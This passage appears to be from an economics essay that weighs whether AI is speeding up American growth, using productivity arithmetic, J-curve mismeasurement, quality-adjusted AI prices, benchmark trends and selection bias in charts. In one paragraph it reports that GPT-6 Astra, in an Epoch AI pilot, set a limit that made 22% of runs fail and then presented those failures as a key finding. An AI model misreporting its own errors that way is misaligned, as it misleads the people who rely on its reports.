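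The last number is close to a guess. Hazan cites a study by Workday, a business-software company, in which checking and correcting AI's output took up 37–40% of the time workers had supposedly saved. Some of the remaining 60% or so goes to longer breaks or to work that then waits for somebody else. In Demirer and colleagues' software data, releases rose only a sixth as much as commits.

| Assumptions | Gain in output per hour |
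|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6% |
| 80% of workers use AI | 1.2% |
| Users spend 36% of their hours with AI | 1.8% |
| Each hour of use saves 40 minutes | 1.6% |
| All saved time becomes output | 1.2% |
| One-sixth of saved time becomes output | 0.2% |
| One-sixth becomes output, and each hour saves only 8 minutes | 0.1% |
| The four higher values together | 19% |

No single change in the table is enough to transform national growth, but all four together would be. Their combined gain of 19% over ten years would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, slightly more than Goldman Sachs forecast. This would still be a level effect, meaning that growth would return to its earlier rate once the gain was complete.

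The calculation treats every hour as equally valuable, but AI users tend to have better-paid jobs, so the estimate is somewhat low. It also leaves out improvements in quality and work that nobody would have attempted without AI, though some of that extra work may be worth very little, such as an app that nobody downloads.

For growth to keep accelerating, the product of the four terms would have to rise by more each year. That could happen for a while as AI spreads, but three of the terms can't exceed 100%. The fourth, the time saved per hour of use, has no such limit. If an agent does ten hours' work for every hour a person spends instructing and checking it, each hour of use saves nine hours. With the other starting values unchanged, the gain would be 22%. If only one-sixth of the saved time became output, the gain would be 7%. As agents improve, the gain depends more on whether people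 can review, finish and sell what the agents produce.

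## Whether GDP misses or misdates AI's contribution

Official statistics might show little of AI's effect because they miss part of what it produces, or record it in the wrong year. Both kinds of error exist, but the error has to keep growing to hide an acceleration. If statisticians missed one percentage point of growth every year, true growth would be 3% when they reported 2%, but it would be just as steady as the official figure. If true growth rose from 2% to 3% and then 4% while official growth stayed at 2%, they would have missed one point in the second year and two in the third.

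### A year spent redesigning the work

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain such delays by the work firms must do before a general-purpose technology pays off, such as retraining staff, rewriting procedures and reorganising departments. This work creates intangible capital that helps produce output for years, but statisticians don't count it as investment, although they count software and research.

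A hypothetical insurer has 100 employees and usually produces 100 units of output a year. It wants AI to handle routine claims, so ten employees spend a year redesigning the work.

| Year | Measured output | Value of the redesign work | Measured TFP | True TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 to 6 | 102.5 | 0 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

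In the first year the other 90 employees produce 90% of the usual output. The firm pays as many people as before, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. If the ten had built an office instead, statisticians would have counted the building as output.

From the second year all 100 employees handle claims, and the new procedures raise output to 102.5. The procedures are an input, much like a machine, but nobody has recorded them, so the extra output looks like a rise in TFP. The procedures are out of date after five years. At an interest rate of 8%, five yearly gains of 2.5 are worth about 10 in the year of the redesign, which is the output the firm gave up that year. The firm has made an ordinary investment and its true TFP does not change, but its measured TFP falls by 10% and then rises by 14%.

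Across the economy, firms redesign their work at different times, which smooths the curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the error in measured growth:

*true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = m × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital stock)*

*s* is recorded investment in the technology as a share of output, and *m* is the value of the unrecorded work that accompanies each dollar of it. Suppose that recorded AI investment is 1.3% of GDP and that each dollar comes with a dollar of unrecorded retraining and redesign. If investment grows by 60% a year and the stock of capital by 40%, measured TFP growth is too low by about a quarter of a percentage point (1 × 0.013 × 0.2 = 0.0026). If investment keeps growing at a constant rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too. The error then disappears because the missing output and the missing input cancel out, though firms may still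 be doing a lot of unrecorded work. If investment then slows, measured TFP growth is too high.

To estimate *m*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared companies' market values with the assets on their books. Each dollar of research capital was associated with two to three dollars of market value, and they treated the excess over one dollar mainly as unrecorded capital. They report that, after this correction, TFP was higher than the official figure by 11.3% at the end of 2004 and 15.9% at the end of 2017. In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) attribute the 15.9% to intangible capital related to computer hardware and software.

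Those two figures imply that official statistics understated TFP growth by about 0.3 points a year from 2004 to 2017. In Li's figures, TFP growth fell by 1.5 points after the computer boom, so the J-curve explains little of that slowdown. It explains even less if official statistics also understated growth before 2004, as the 11.3% suggests. Relying on market values is also risky, because a company can be worth more than its assets if it has few competitors or if investors are too optimistic.

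### How much could a J-curve hide now?

The 2018 paper roughly estimates how much unrecorded work on AI it would take to explain the slowdown in American growth. Annual growth had slowed by 0.55 percentage points, or $107 billion of output at the 2017 size of the economy. Companies were investing $26–39 billion in AI, so the unrecorded work would have had to be worth 2.7 to 4.1 times the recorded investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this plausible for 2017, but not for earlier years, when AI investment was much smaller. However, $107 billion accounts for only one year's shortfall. Unrecorded work worth the same amount every year lowers the level of measured GDP but doesn't slow its growth after the first year.

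The same logic limits how much growth GDP could be missing today because of a J-curve. For GDP to understate growth by one percentage point a year for three years, unrecorded investment would have to rise by 3% of GDP, or about $1 trillion a year. That is more than the $840 billion a year that Furman estimates companies invest in data centres, computers and communications equipment. If the unrecorded investment were all staff time, it would take up nearly 6% of working hours, but American employees spend only about 5% of their hours using generative AI for any purpose.

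Suppose instead that people spend 1% of their working time retraining and redesigning work for AI, and that they spent none three years ago. GDP would then miss about 0.5% of output, which would lower measured growth by less than 0.2 percentage points a year. Nobody has measured this time well, and it includes meetings and courses in which no one uses AI, so the true figure could be a few times larger. But it would have to be much larger to hide a sharp acceleration in growth.

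### Telling a J-curve from no effect

Weak productivity growth is consistent with both the early part of a J-curve and a technology that has no effect. In his Economic Innovation Group paper, Syverson notes that earlier technologies may have depressed measured productivity for well over a decade, so persistently slow growth would not show that AI was having no effect. He thinks it is too early to say where AI is on the curve. His warning is fair, but it also means believers in the J-curve can explain away ten years of disappointing figures, so other tests are needed.

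One way to test for a J-curve is to compare industries. Early in a J-curve, the industries that use AI most should show slower productivity growth than the others, because they are doing most of the unrecorded work. Comparisons so far have found similar or slightly faster growth in those industries. That isn't what one would expect early in a J-curve, but it doesn't rule one out, since real gains could be offsetting the dip.

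Records of individual firms would be more informative, provided they included the hours spent on training and redesign. Firms that spend more of these hours should first fall behind similar firms, then overtake them if AI raises productivity or only catch up if it has no effect. The first year of data can't distinguish the two cases, because a failed redesign takes as many hours as a successful one. If firms spend hardly any time on redesign, a J-curve can't be causing GDP to understate AI's contribution by much.

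If the economy had entered the J-curve's harvest phase in 2025, as Brynjolfsson argued, official figures would now be overstating TFP growth, and the J-curve could not also justify raising them to correct for undercounting. As in the insurer example, measured growth that is low at first and high later can look like an acceleration even when true growth is constant.

### Pricing AI at constant quality

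Statisticians can also undercount AI by using the wrong price. To build a deflator, they have to decide what counts as the same product. Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month two years in a row, but in the second year the company switches to a model that is twice as good. Statisticians can record an unchanged price, or they can adjust for quality and record a 50% fall. With the adjustment, the same spending counts as twice as much real output.

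Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, apply a very large quality adjustment to the American AI industry. They use the electricity consumed by AI data centres to estimate how many hours the chips ran, then multiply by the rent for each type of chip. By this method, the computing was worth $219 billion in 2025, up from $37 billion in 2023. They assume that half of it goes to research and training and half to inference (running finished models for users), and that companies sell AI services for 1.5 times the cost of inference.

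They then imagine the industry as an island that trades with the rest of the economy, and calculate its "AI GDP" for 2025:

*$110 billion of training + $164 billion of services − $23 billion of electricity and labour = $251 billion*

That is close to the revenue of American passenger airlines, and about 145% more than in 2024. After quality adjustment, growth was about 2,600%.

The gap comes mostly from the falling price of tokens, the fragments of words that AI models process and companies charge for. Korinek and McKelvey use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and follow the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance. This price fell by about 97% a year, so each year a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens of the same quality. Answers also became about 2.2 times longer each year, which reduces the gain to a factor of 16. Multiplying this by the 2.4-fold growth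 in spending on inference gives a roughly 39-fold rise in output. For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds a year. Their policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* ranks these better algorithms ahead of new data centres and better chips as a source of growth.

AI output in 2025 would be worth $31 trillion at 2023 prices, roughly as much as the American economy produces in a year. Nobody would have bought that much at those prices, so the figure is a poor measure of how much AI is worth to its users.

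Other ways of measuring the price give much smaller adjustments. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices and estimates each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks. A matched-model index, the usual official method, compares the price of the same model from month to month. It fell only 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. A hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and then holds quality constant, fell about 40% a year.

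| How the price is measured | Change in price per year | Implied growth of AI services in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No change assumed | 0 | 2.4 times |
| Same model over time (Zhu) | −7% | 2.6 times |
| All models at constant capability, January 2025 to July 2026 (Zhu) | −40% | 4 times |
| All models at constant capability, 2025 only (Zhu) | −55% | 5 times |
| Cheapest model at each level, allowing for longer answers (Korinek and McKelvey) | −94% | 39 times |

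The last column applies each price change to the same 2.4-fold rise in spending. The two studies' results differ partly because Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model at each level, while Zhu includes all models on sale, and many customers don't buy the cheapest. But even the cheapest of the more capable models in Zhu's data fell in price by only 37–57% a year, depending on the capability cutoff.

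Zhu's estimate of the yearly fall in price is uncertain, with a 95% range from 10% to 59%. Six of the benchmarks showed signs that their questions had leaked into models' training data. Leaving out those benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated fall to 29% a year, with a range that included no fall. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, and benchmarks are much better at ranking models than at measuring the gaps between them.

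The price of a completed task may not have fallen. Newer models often use more tokens to finish the same job, and Zhu could not establish a decline after accounting for this, though the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. The price per token also stopped falling between January and July 2026. If that is right, the quality that official figures miss grew more slowly this year than last, whereas a hidden acceleration would require it to grow faster.

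### How much of it belongs in GDP

If all the quality improvements that Korinek and McKelvey measured had passed directly into final output, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They call this an upper bound and do not claim that mismeasurement is already large enough to change headline figures materially.

The upper bound depends heavily on which year's prices one uses. AI GDP was about 0.3% of the American economy in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. At 2024 prices, its 27-fold growth would add about 9 percentage points to US growth in 2025. At 2025 prices it would add only 0.8 points, because AI had become so much cheaper that even the larger quantity was a small part of the economy. The BEA uses a kind of average of the two, which gives about 5 points, close to the upper bound. The faster the price of AI falls, the less each unit counts toward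 later growth. For decades chips improved enormously while the semiconductor industry's share of GDP barely changed.

Most AI services are also intermediate products, like the servers that an insurer rents to process claims. If a quality adjustment raises the AI company's real output 16-fold, it raises the insurer's real purchases by the same amount, and the two increases cancel out in GDP. If the insurer sells more policies, GDP includes the gain without any adjustment to the price of AI.

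The adjustment matters more for AI that counts as final output. Household subscriptions count, but the bank data that Knightley cites suggest they total only about $1 billion a year. Training also counts, as investment, and is much larger. By the same method as above, adjusting it for better algorithms would add roughly half a percentage point to growth in 2025. This assumes that training with nine times as much effective computing produces nine times as much valuable capital, which is doubtful when a better model can replace the trained one within months.

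Higher benchmark scores do not necessarily bring economic gains. A model that improves from 60% to 90% on graduate physics questions may summarise emails no better than before, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. Customers for whom last year's model was good enough gain little from this year's, even if the price index implies a large improvement.

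### The debate over the internet

Economists had a similar argument about the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. Some suspected that statisticians were missing the benefits of smartphones and online services. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) and Syverson (2017), whom Korinek and McKelvey cite, concluded that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slowdown, and that it matched the slowdown's pattern across countries poorly.

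If American labour productivity had really kept growing at nearly 3% a year, instead of the roughly 1.5% officially recorded, the official figures would have been missing about a fifth of all output after thirteen years. Known errors were much too small to explain such a gap. The economist Jerry Hausman found that official telephone prices rose 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because statisticians were slow to include mobile phones. In an industry that makes up 2% of spending, that error lowers measured total growth by less than 0.05 points a year.

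If unmeasured digital output had caused the apparent slowdown, growth should have slowed more in countries with more digital technology, and it didn't. Measurement error also has to get worse over time to make growth appear to slow. If statisticians missed as much growth in the 1990s as in the 2010s, both growth rates were too low, but the fall between them was real.

Korinek and McKelvey accept this conclusion about the past but argue that AI could be different. Computers and the internet helped people do their work, so people's time and attention limited the gains. AI may replace labour, which would remove that limit. They add that once customers compare AI's price with a worker's wage instead of the price of last year's AI, that price may fall more slowly and AI's growth could raise GDP more directly.

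This is a reason to build better statistics before they become urgent, but it doesn't show that current figures are badly wrong. If AI replaced many workers and those workers found other jobs, the extra output would mostly be ordinary goods and services that statisticians already count. The risk of error is greatest where they can't observe output. Governments don't sell most of their services, for example, so statisticians value them largely by what they cost. If a city used AI to issue the same number of building permits with half the staff, its measured output would fall.

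### Services without a price

Many people use AI for free, and GDP doesn't count that use because there is no sale. Suppose someone asks a free chatbot to draft a letter that a lawyer would have written for $300. The customer gets the letter and can spend the $300 on something else, but the lawyer's lost fee lowers measured output unless the lawyer finds other work. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate includes free use because it starts from the computing done in data centres instead of companies' revenue.

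GDP-B is an attempt to count such benefits by adding the value of new and free goods to conventional output. To estimate what a service is worth to people, researchers offer them money to give it up for a month and find the smallest payment each person will accept. They carry out some of the offers so that participants have a reason to answer honestly. Brynjolfsson and four co-authors, who published the method in 2025, calculated that including Facebook would have raised measured American growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year.

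Free AI chatbots could well be worth more to users than Facebook. If 100 million Americans each wanted $100 a month to give up their chatbot, the chatbots would be worth $120 billion a year, or about 0.4% of GDP. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT's release, that would add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. To add a full point, their value would have to rise by about $340 billion every year, or $1,000 per US resident.

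GDP-B also differs from GDP because it measures how much people benefit rather than how much the economy produces for sale. Radio, television and search engines were free to use too, so a comparison that adds the benefits of free AI to recent growth should make the same correction for earlier decades.

### When computers get more expensive

Rising prices can also make AI's contribution look too large. Baker reports that the price of computers and related equipment, which had fallen for decades until the AI boom, rose at an annualised rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Combined with the 37.4% growth in real computer investment that Rainey reported, this implies that spending grew at a rate of about 55%. Measuring real investment by spending would therefore have overstated its growth by nearly half.

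Official data support the recent rise in computer prices, but not the date given for the turn. In BEA's *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, computer prices fell by about 17% a year from 1995 to 2004, but by only 1% a year in the 2010s. They reached their lowest point in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and had risen by 8% by 2025. The sharp increase came in the first quarter of 2026, when prices rose at an annualised rate of about 14%, judging by the BEA index. In the previous five quarters, the annualised change was never above 4.1%, according to BEA's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* price series.

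Baker's 13.1% comes from the first estimate for the third quarter and may have changed since. In November the BEA lowered its estimate of inflation across everything Americans buy, from 3.0% to 2.7%, but left consumer price inflation at 2.1%. The revision must therefore have come from the prices of investment goods or government purchases, which could include computers.

Over a full year, higher prices explain less of the boom in computer spending. Spending rose by 73.3% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *Private fixed investment* series. After adjusting for price changes, it rose by 65.4%, according to BEA's *Real gross private domestic investment* series, so most of the growth was real. The difference between the two rates matters more for companies' spending plans, which are in current dollars.

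Small errors in the deflators can distort real GDP when a country imports most of the equipment. Suppose American companies buy $100 billion of servers, $90 billion of them imported, and prices have risen by 10%. Real investment minus real imports is then about $9 billion. If statisticians recorded a price rise of 5% for the investment and 15% for the imports, they would calculate the difference as about $17 billion and overstate real GDP by about $8 billion.

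The official price index for computers may also be rising too fast. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that computing capacity grew faster than spending on it in 2025, which implies that a unit of AI computing became about 23% cheaper as companies installed newer chips. The BEA's computer price index rose 1.6% that year. If the index misses some of the improvement in AI chips, real investment has grown faster than official figures show. But correcting the index would also raise real imports, so GDP would change much less than investment.

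## The AI industry's own growth curves and the choice of data

The strongest case that growth is about to accelerate rests on the AI industry's own figures, because many of them double more than once a year. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that AI models can now finish software tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The figures come from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's earlier estimates of the doubling time were 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023. The latest is about 110 days, so task length may be growing faster than exponentially.

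Forecasters underestimated some of this growth. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the length would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By November the models had reached a working week, or about 40 hours, which was the top of her range.

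Computing capacity is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that it grew 2.6 times in a year, and that the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the connections between chips, grew 4.6 times. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The record for computing power at a single data centre doubles every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, has doubled its revenue, apparently over a year, according to the AI business podcast SmarterX.

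| Measure | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software task that AI can finish | 10 times | 3.6 months |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6 times | 5.5 months |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 times | 6 months |
| Record for one data centre | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| AI computing capacity | 2.6 times | 8.7 months |
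| Nvidia's revenue | about 2 times | about a year |
| World output (OECD forecast for 2026) | 1.03 times | 22 years |

Several of these rows measure the same investment boom, so they are not independent evidence. Nvidia's revenue comes largely from other companies' spending on data centres. The amount customers pay to use AI would be better evidence of its value.

Benchmark scores have also risen steeply, though they have no useful doubling time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts the model at 166 on Epoch AI's capability index, two points above its nearest rival at the time.

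AI may already be speeding up its own development. A heavily redacted METR study in November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If so, the research loop in the growth models has started in at least one company.

### How a small sector can lift the total

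A fast-growing industry hardly affects GDP while it is small, and then affects it a great deal. An economy's growth is the average of the growth of its parts, weighted by their shares of output:

*total growth = AI's share × AI's growth + the rest's share × the rest's growth*

Suppose that AI makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2%.

| Year | AI's share at the start | Growth of the whole economy |
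|---|---|---|
| Three years earlier | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 14.7% |

Neither part of the economy speeds up, but the total follows the accelerationist curve because the faster-growing part becomes a larger share of it. This is the best reply to people who cite flat GDP figures. Three years before the start, AI would have added about a tenth of a percentage point to growth, less than an ordinary revision.

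The starting values are plausible. "AI GDP", as Korinek and McKelvey measure it, was 0.8% of the American economy in 2025, after growing by about 145% in a year. The same growth rate in 2026 would add 1.2 percentage points to American growth. But the OECD expects the American economy to grow by 2.5%, which would leave only 1.3 points for everything else. Either AI's output grew more slowly this year, or the rest of the economy did. The war could explain some of any slowdown in the rest of the economy.

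In the table, the rest of the economy is assumed to grow at 2% whatever AI does, but AI may reduce output in other industries. For example, an insurer that pays an AI company to process claims adds less to GDP itself. If other industries lost 50 cents of output for each extra dollar of AI output, growth in the third year would be 3.8% instead of 5.7%.

On the other hand, official figures may leave out part of the fast-growing sector. Epoch AI estimates that they understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States from chips made abroad. It thinks the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. A growing error could hide an acceleration in the United States, though correcting it would add less to measured world growth if other countries' figures already include some of the income.

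### Prices, power and chips

The arithmetic also assumes that AI's price doesn't fall relative to other prices. An industry's weight in GDP depends on how much people spend on its products. If AI output doubles every year but its price falls by 30% a year, spending on AI grows by only 40% a year, and total growth in the third year is 3.8%. If the price halves every year, spending on AI doesn't grow, so total growth stays at about 3%.

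By some measures, the price of AI has fallen much faster than that. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Customers who were happy with last year's performance would have to buy 13 times as much of it to keep their spending constant. Many switch to better models instead, so the average price they pay falls more slowly. But falling prices still make growth in AI companies' revenue a better guide to GDP than growth in their models' abilities or in the amount of text the models produce.

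Physical limits will matter more as the industry grows. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be 119 times as large after five years. Even if chips did 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, the industry would need 22 times as much electricity by then. If it used 1% of a country's supply today, it would need more than a fifth of today's supply in five years. Hardly any country has expanded its supply that fast.

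The supply of chips limits the number of AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million agents at once, based on leading models. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million people with 40-hour weeks. More efficient models could raise the number of agents to billions. So a shortage of chips alone doesn't rule out a large effect on output. Epoch AI also points out that someone, or some system, would have to divide the work among so many agents and combine the results. Nobody knows how well that would work with a million of them.

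### Checkable and open-ended work

AI has improved most at work that a computer can check. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by having it make many attempts at a task and rewarding the ones that succeed. A program can mark millions of attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research.

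METR's November update included some work of that second kind. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research, but they note that most tests of that idea use tasks whose results are easy to verify. When they asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The three also argue that organisations change more slowly than AI does, so better models alone won't set the pace of economic change.

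Epoch AI has tried to automate its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 met an average of 82% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its staff, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's capability index. Models with similar scores on an index built from benchmarks can therefore differ greatly in practical usefulness.

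An earlier round of the same test shows why a score of 65% may be worth little. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who knows the subject has to catch a mistake like that, which may use up much of the time saved.

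The mathematician and blogger dynomight gives a first-hand example of weak links in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026). AI can often do in minutes what used to take dynomight hours, but it makes dynomight only about 50% more productive overall because it is still bad at some other steps. This is one person's impression, from a field that suits AI unusually well.

Results from paid work support the same conclusion. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as a floor plan or an animated advertisement, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best model, Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The models did no worse on long projects than on short ones, so the length of software task that AI can finish doesn't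 predict how much of this freelance work it can do.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths Naam derives from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He had to infer METR's figures for these models from their scores on Epoch AI's index, which adds some error, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

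AI is still improving at open-ended work. When the Remote Labor Index began, less than a year before the Fable 5 result, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's best model met 65% of Epoch AI's criteria in October and 82% in November. The economic effect may also arrive in steps, since a firm can hand over a task only when the result is good enough to use. Epoch AI now partly automates one kind of chart because AI reached that point, and it removed the chart from the test. Removing it was sensible, but a test that drops each task once AI can do it will always make AI look unable to do the work.

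### Picking the series

People share steeply rising charts more than flat ones, so a collection of popular AI charts would look impressive even if most of the economy were unaffected. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing what to measure before they know the results.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, comes close to this. The post ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and finds that 32 of the top 100 fell in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Because other mathematicians' papers determine the list, djbinder couldn't fill it with problems that AI happened to solve, provided the papers came before the solutions. This is about as clear as evidence of acceleration gets, but it comes from a field where proofs are checkable and which makes up a tiny part of the economy.

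A list of successes is much harder to interpret without the failures. In August 2026 Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's model had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures the company tried. By then, AI systems had solved three of the 50 open problems on Epoch AI's fixed list, mostly less interesting ones. Such figures can quickly go out of date.

Counting every case can also give a different answer from counting only the important cases. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that databases of known software flaws are growing much faster than databases of flaws that attackers have exploited. Growth has also accelerated less in the more severe categories.

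Some benchmarks deliberately select promising fields. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) test models on chip design, finance, law, biology and other areas where they expect AI to matter most, and leave out government and real estate, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. This is a reasonable way to compare the best models, but the two omitted sectors make up roughly a quarter of American output. Despite the benchmark's name, a rising score would therefore be poor evidence about GDP.

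Grading also affects the curve. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge that matched human graders on older models but put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, when human graders put it at 6.3%. Switching to the automated judge at that point would have made measured success rates jump. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, FrontierMath scores rose across the board after Epoch AI corrected those errors, even though the models hadn't changed.

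### Axes and windows

On an ordinary axis, steady percentage growth eventually looks like a sudden surge. American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, which multiplies it by 29 over two centuries. Half of that increase comes in the last forty years, so the line climbs steeply at the end even with a constant growth rate. A logarithmic axis, on which each step up multiplies the value by the same amount, turns steady growth into a straight line. An upward bend in that line is evidence that the growth rate has risen.

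Logarithmic axes can also mislead when equal distances on them don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Progressing from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both cover the same distance on METR's chart. Some of the past growth may reflect this easy stretch, but the models passed it some time ago, which makes the recent doublings more impressive.

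*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has an even scale, so nobody can say whether capability is growing exponentially. If a model's score improves from 60% to 90%, the same result can be described as a score half again as high, a quarter as many errors, or six times the odds of success. GDP has less of this problem because prices give its units a common value.

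The choice of dates also matters. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of AI computing power doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, a rate that would produce a sixteenfold increase if it continued for a year. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) calculated that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, had doubled every 135 days so far that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically.

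METR's trend holds up in some tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is more reliable than the claim that AI can do a week's work.

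Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is more fragile. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models with different sets of models and trend lines. A single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fitted the points quite well. METR argues that a jump alone can't explain them. Outsiders can't tell how much of the change was a one-time gain, because there are so few models and most of the data is secret.

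Analysts can also choose which countries to cite. Taiwan's growth rate rose steadily from 2023 to 2025, but so did the euro area's, and the euro area makes few AI chips. If growth rates varied at random, the rates for any three years would be in rising order one time in six, so about 30 of 190 countries would seem to be accelerating.

### Three baselines for American productivity

The apparent size of the American productivity pickup depends on the same choices. The growth rates in this table are for output per hour, and the last column shows how much higher output per hour would be after ten years at the recent rate than at the earlier one.

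| Recent growth | Compared with | Difference | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% a year since 2022 | 1.3% in 2013–2019 | 1.1 points | 11% |
| 2.3% a year since the end of 2019 | 1.5% in the previous business cycle | 0.8 points | 8% |
| 2.3% a year since the end of 2019 | 2.2% on average since 1947 | 0.1 points | 1% |

CSIS attributes the first comparison to technology optimists, and the other two come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The recent growth rate is nearly the same in all three rows, so almost all the disagreement comes from which past period serves as the baseline.

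The middle row is the fairest test of whether productivity growth has picked up, because both periods start at the peak of a business cycle and contain one recession and the recovery from it. The 2013–2019 period leaves out the recession and was unusually slow. Recent growth is not exceptional compared with the average since 1947, but that average combines booms and slumps, so a return to it after a slow decade would still be a real improvement.

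An optimist could make the case for acceleration look even stronger by choosing a different sector. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at an annualised rate of 8.9% in nonfinancial corporations but fell at a rate of 0.5% in manufacturing, according to the same Bureau of Labor Statistics release.

### Weak quarters and old data

Sceptics can choose their data just as selectively. Quoting the shutdown quarter at the end of 2025 as proof that AI does nothing is the same mistake as quoting the third quarter of 2026 as proof of a boom. CSIS likewise emphasises a single year in which utilisation-adjusted TFP grew at only a tenth of Li's average rate over a longer period.

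CSIS's comparison of industries is stronger evidence, but it ends in 2024, so it covers only chatbots. Since then, the length of software task that AI can finish has grown nearly fortyfold, even at METR's slower estimate of 131 days per doubling. This growth doesn't show that newer data would support the optimists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its industry figures for 2025 in November 2026. If it keeps to that schedule, figures for 2026, the first year in which agents could finish a full day's software task, will appear in late 2027.

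## Statistical tests and market prices as early signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus lists six changes that should appear in the statistics as an economy approaches a "singularity", which he defines as growth of more than 20% a year. In the final version, published in 2021, he concluded that the singularity was not near.

### Six signs of a singularity

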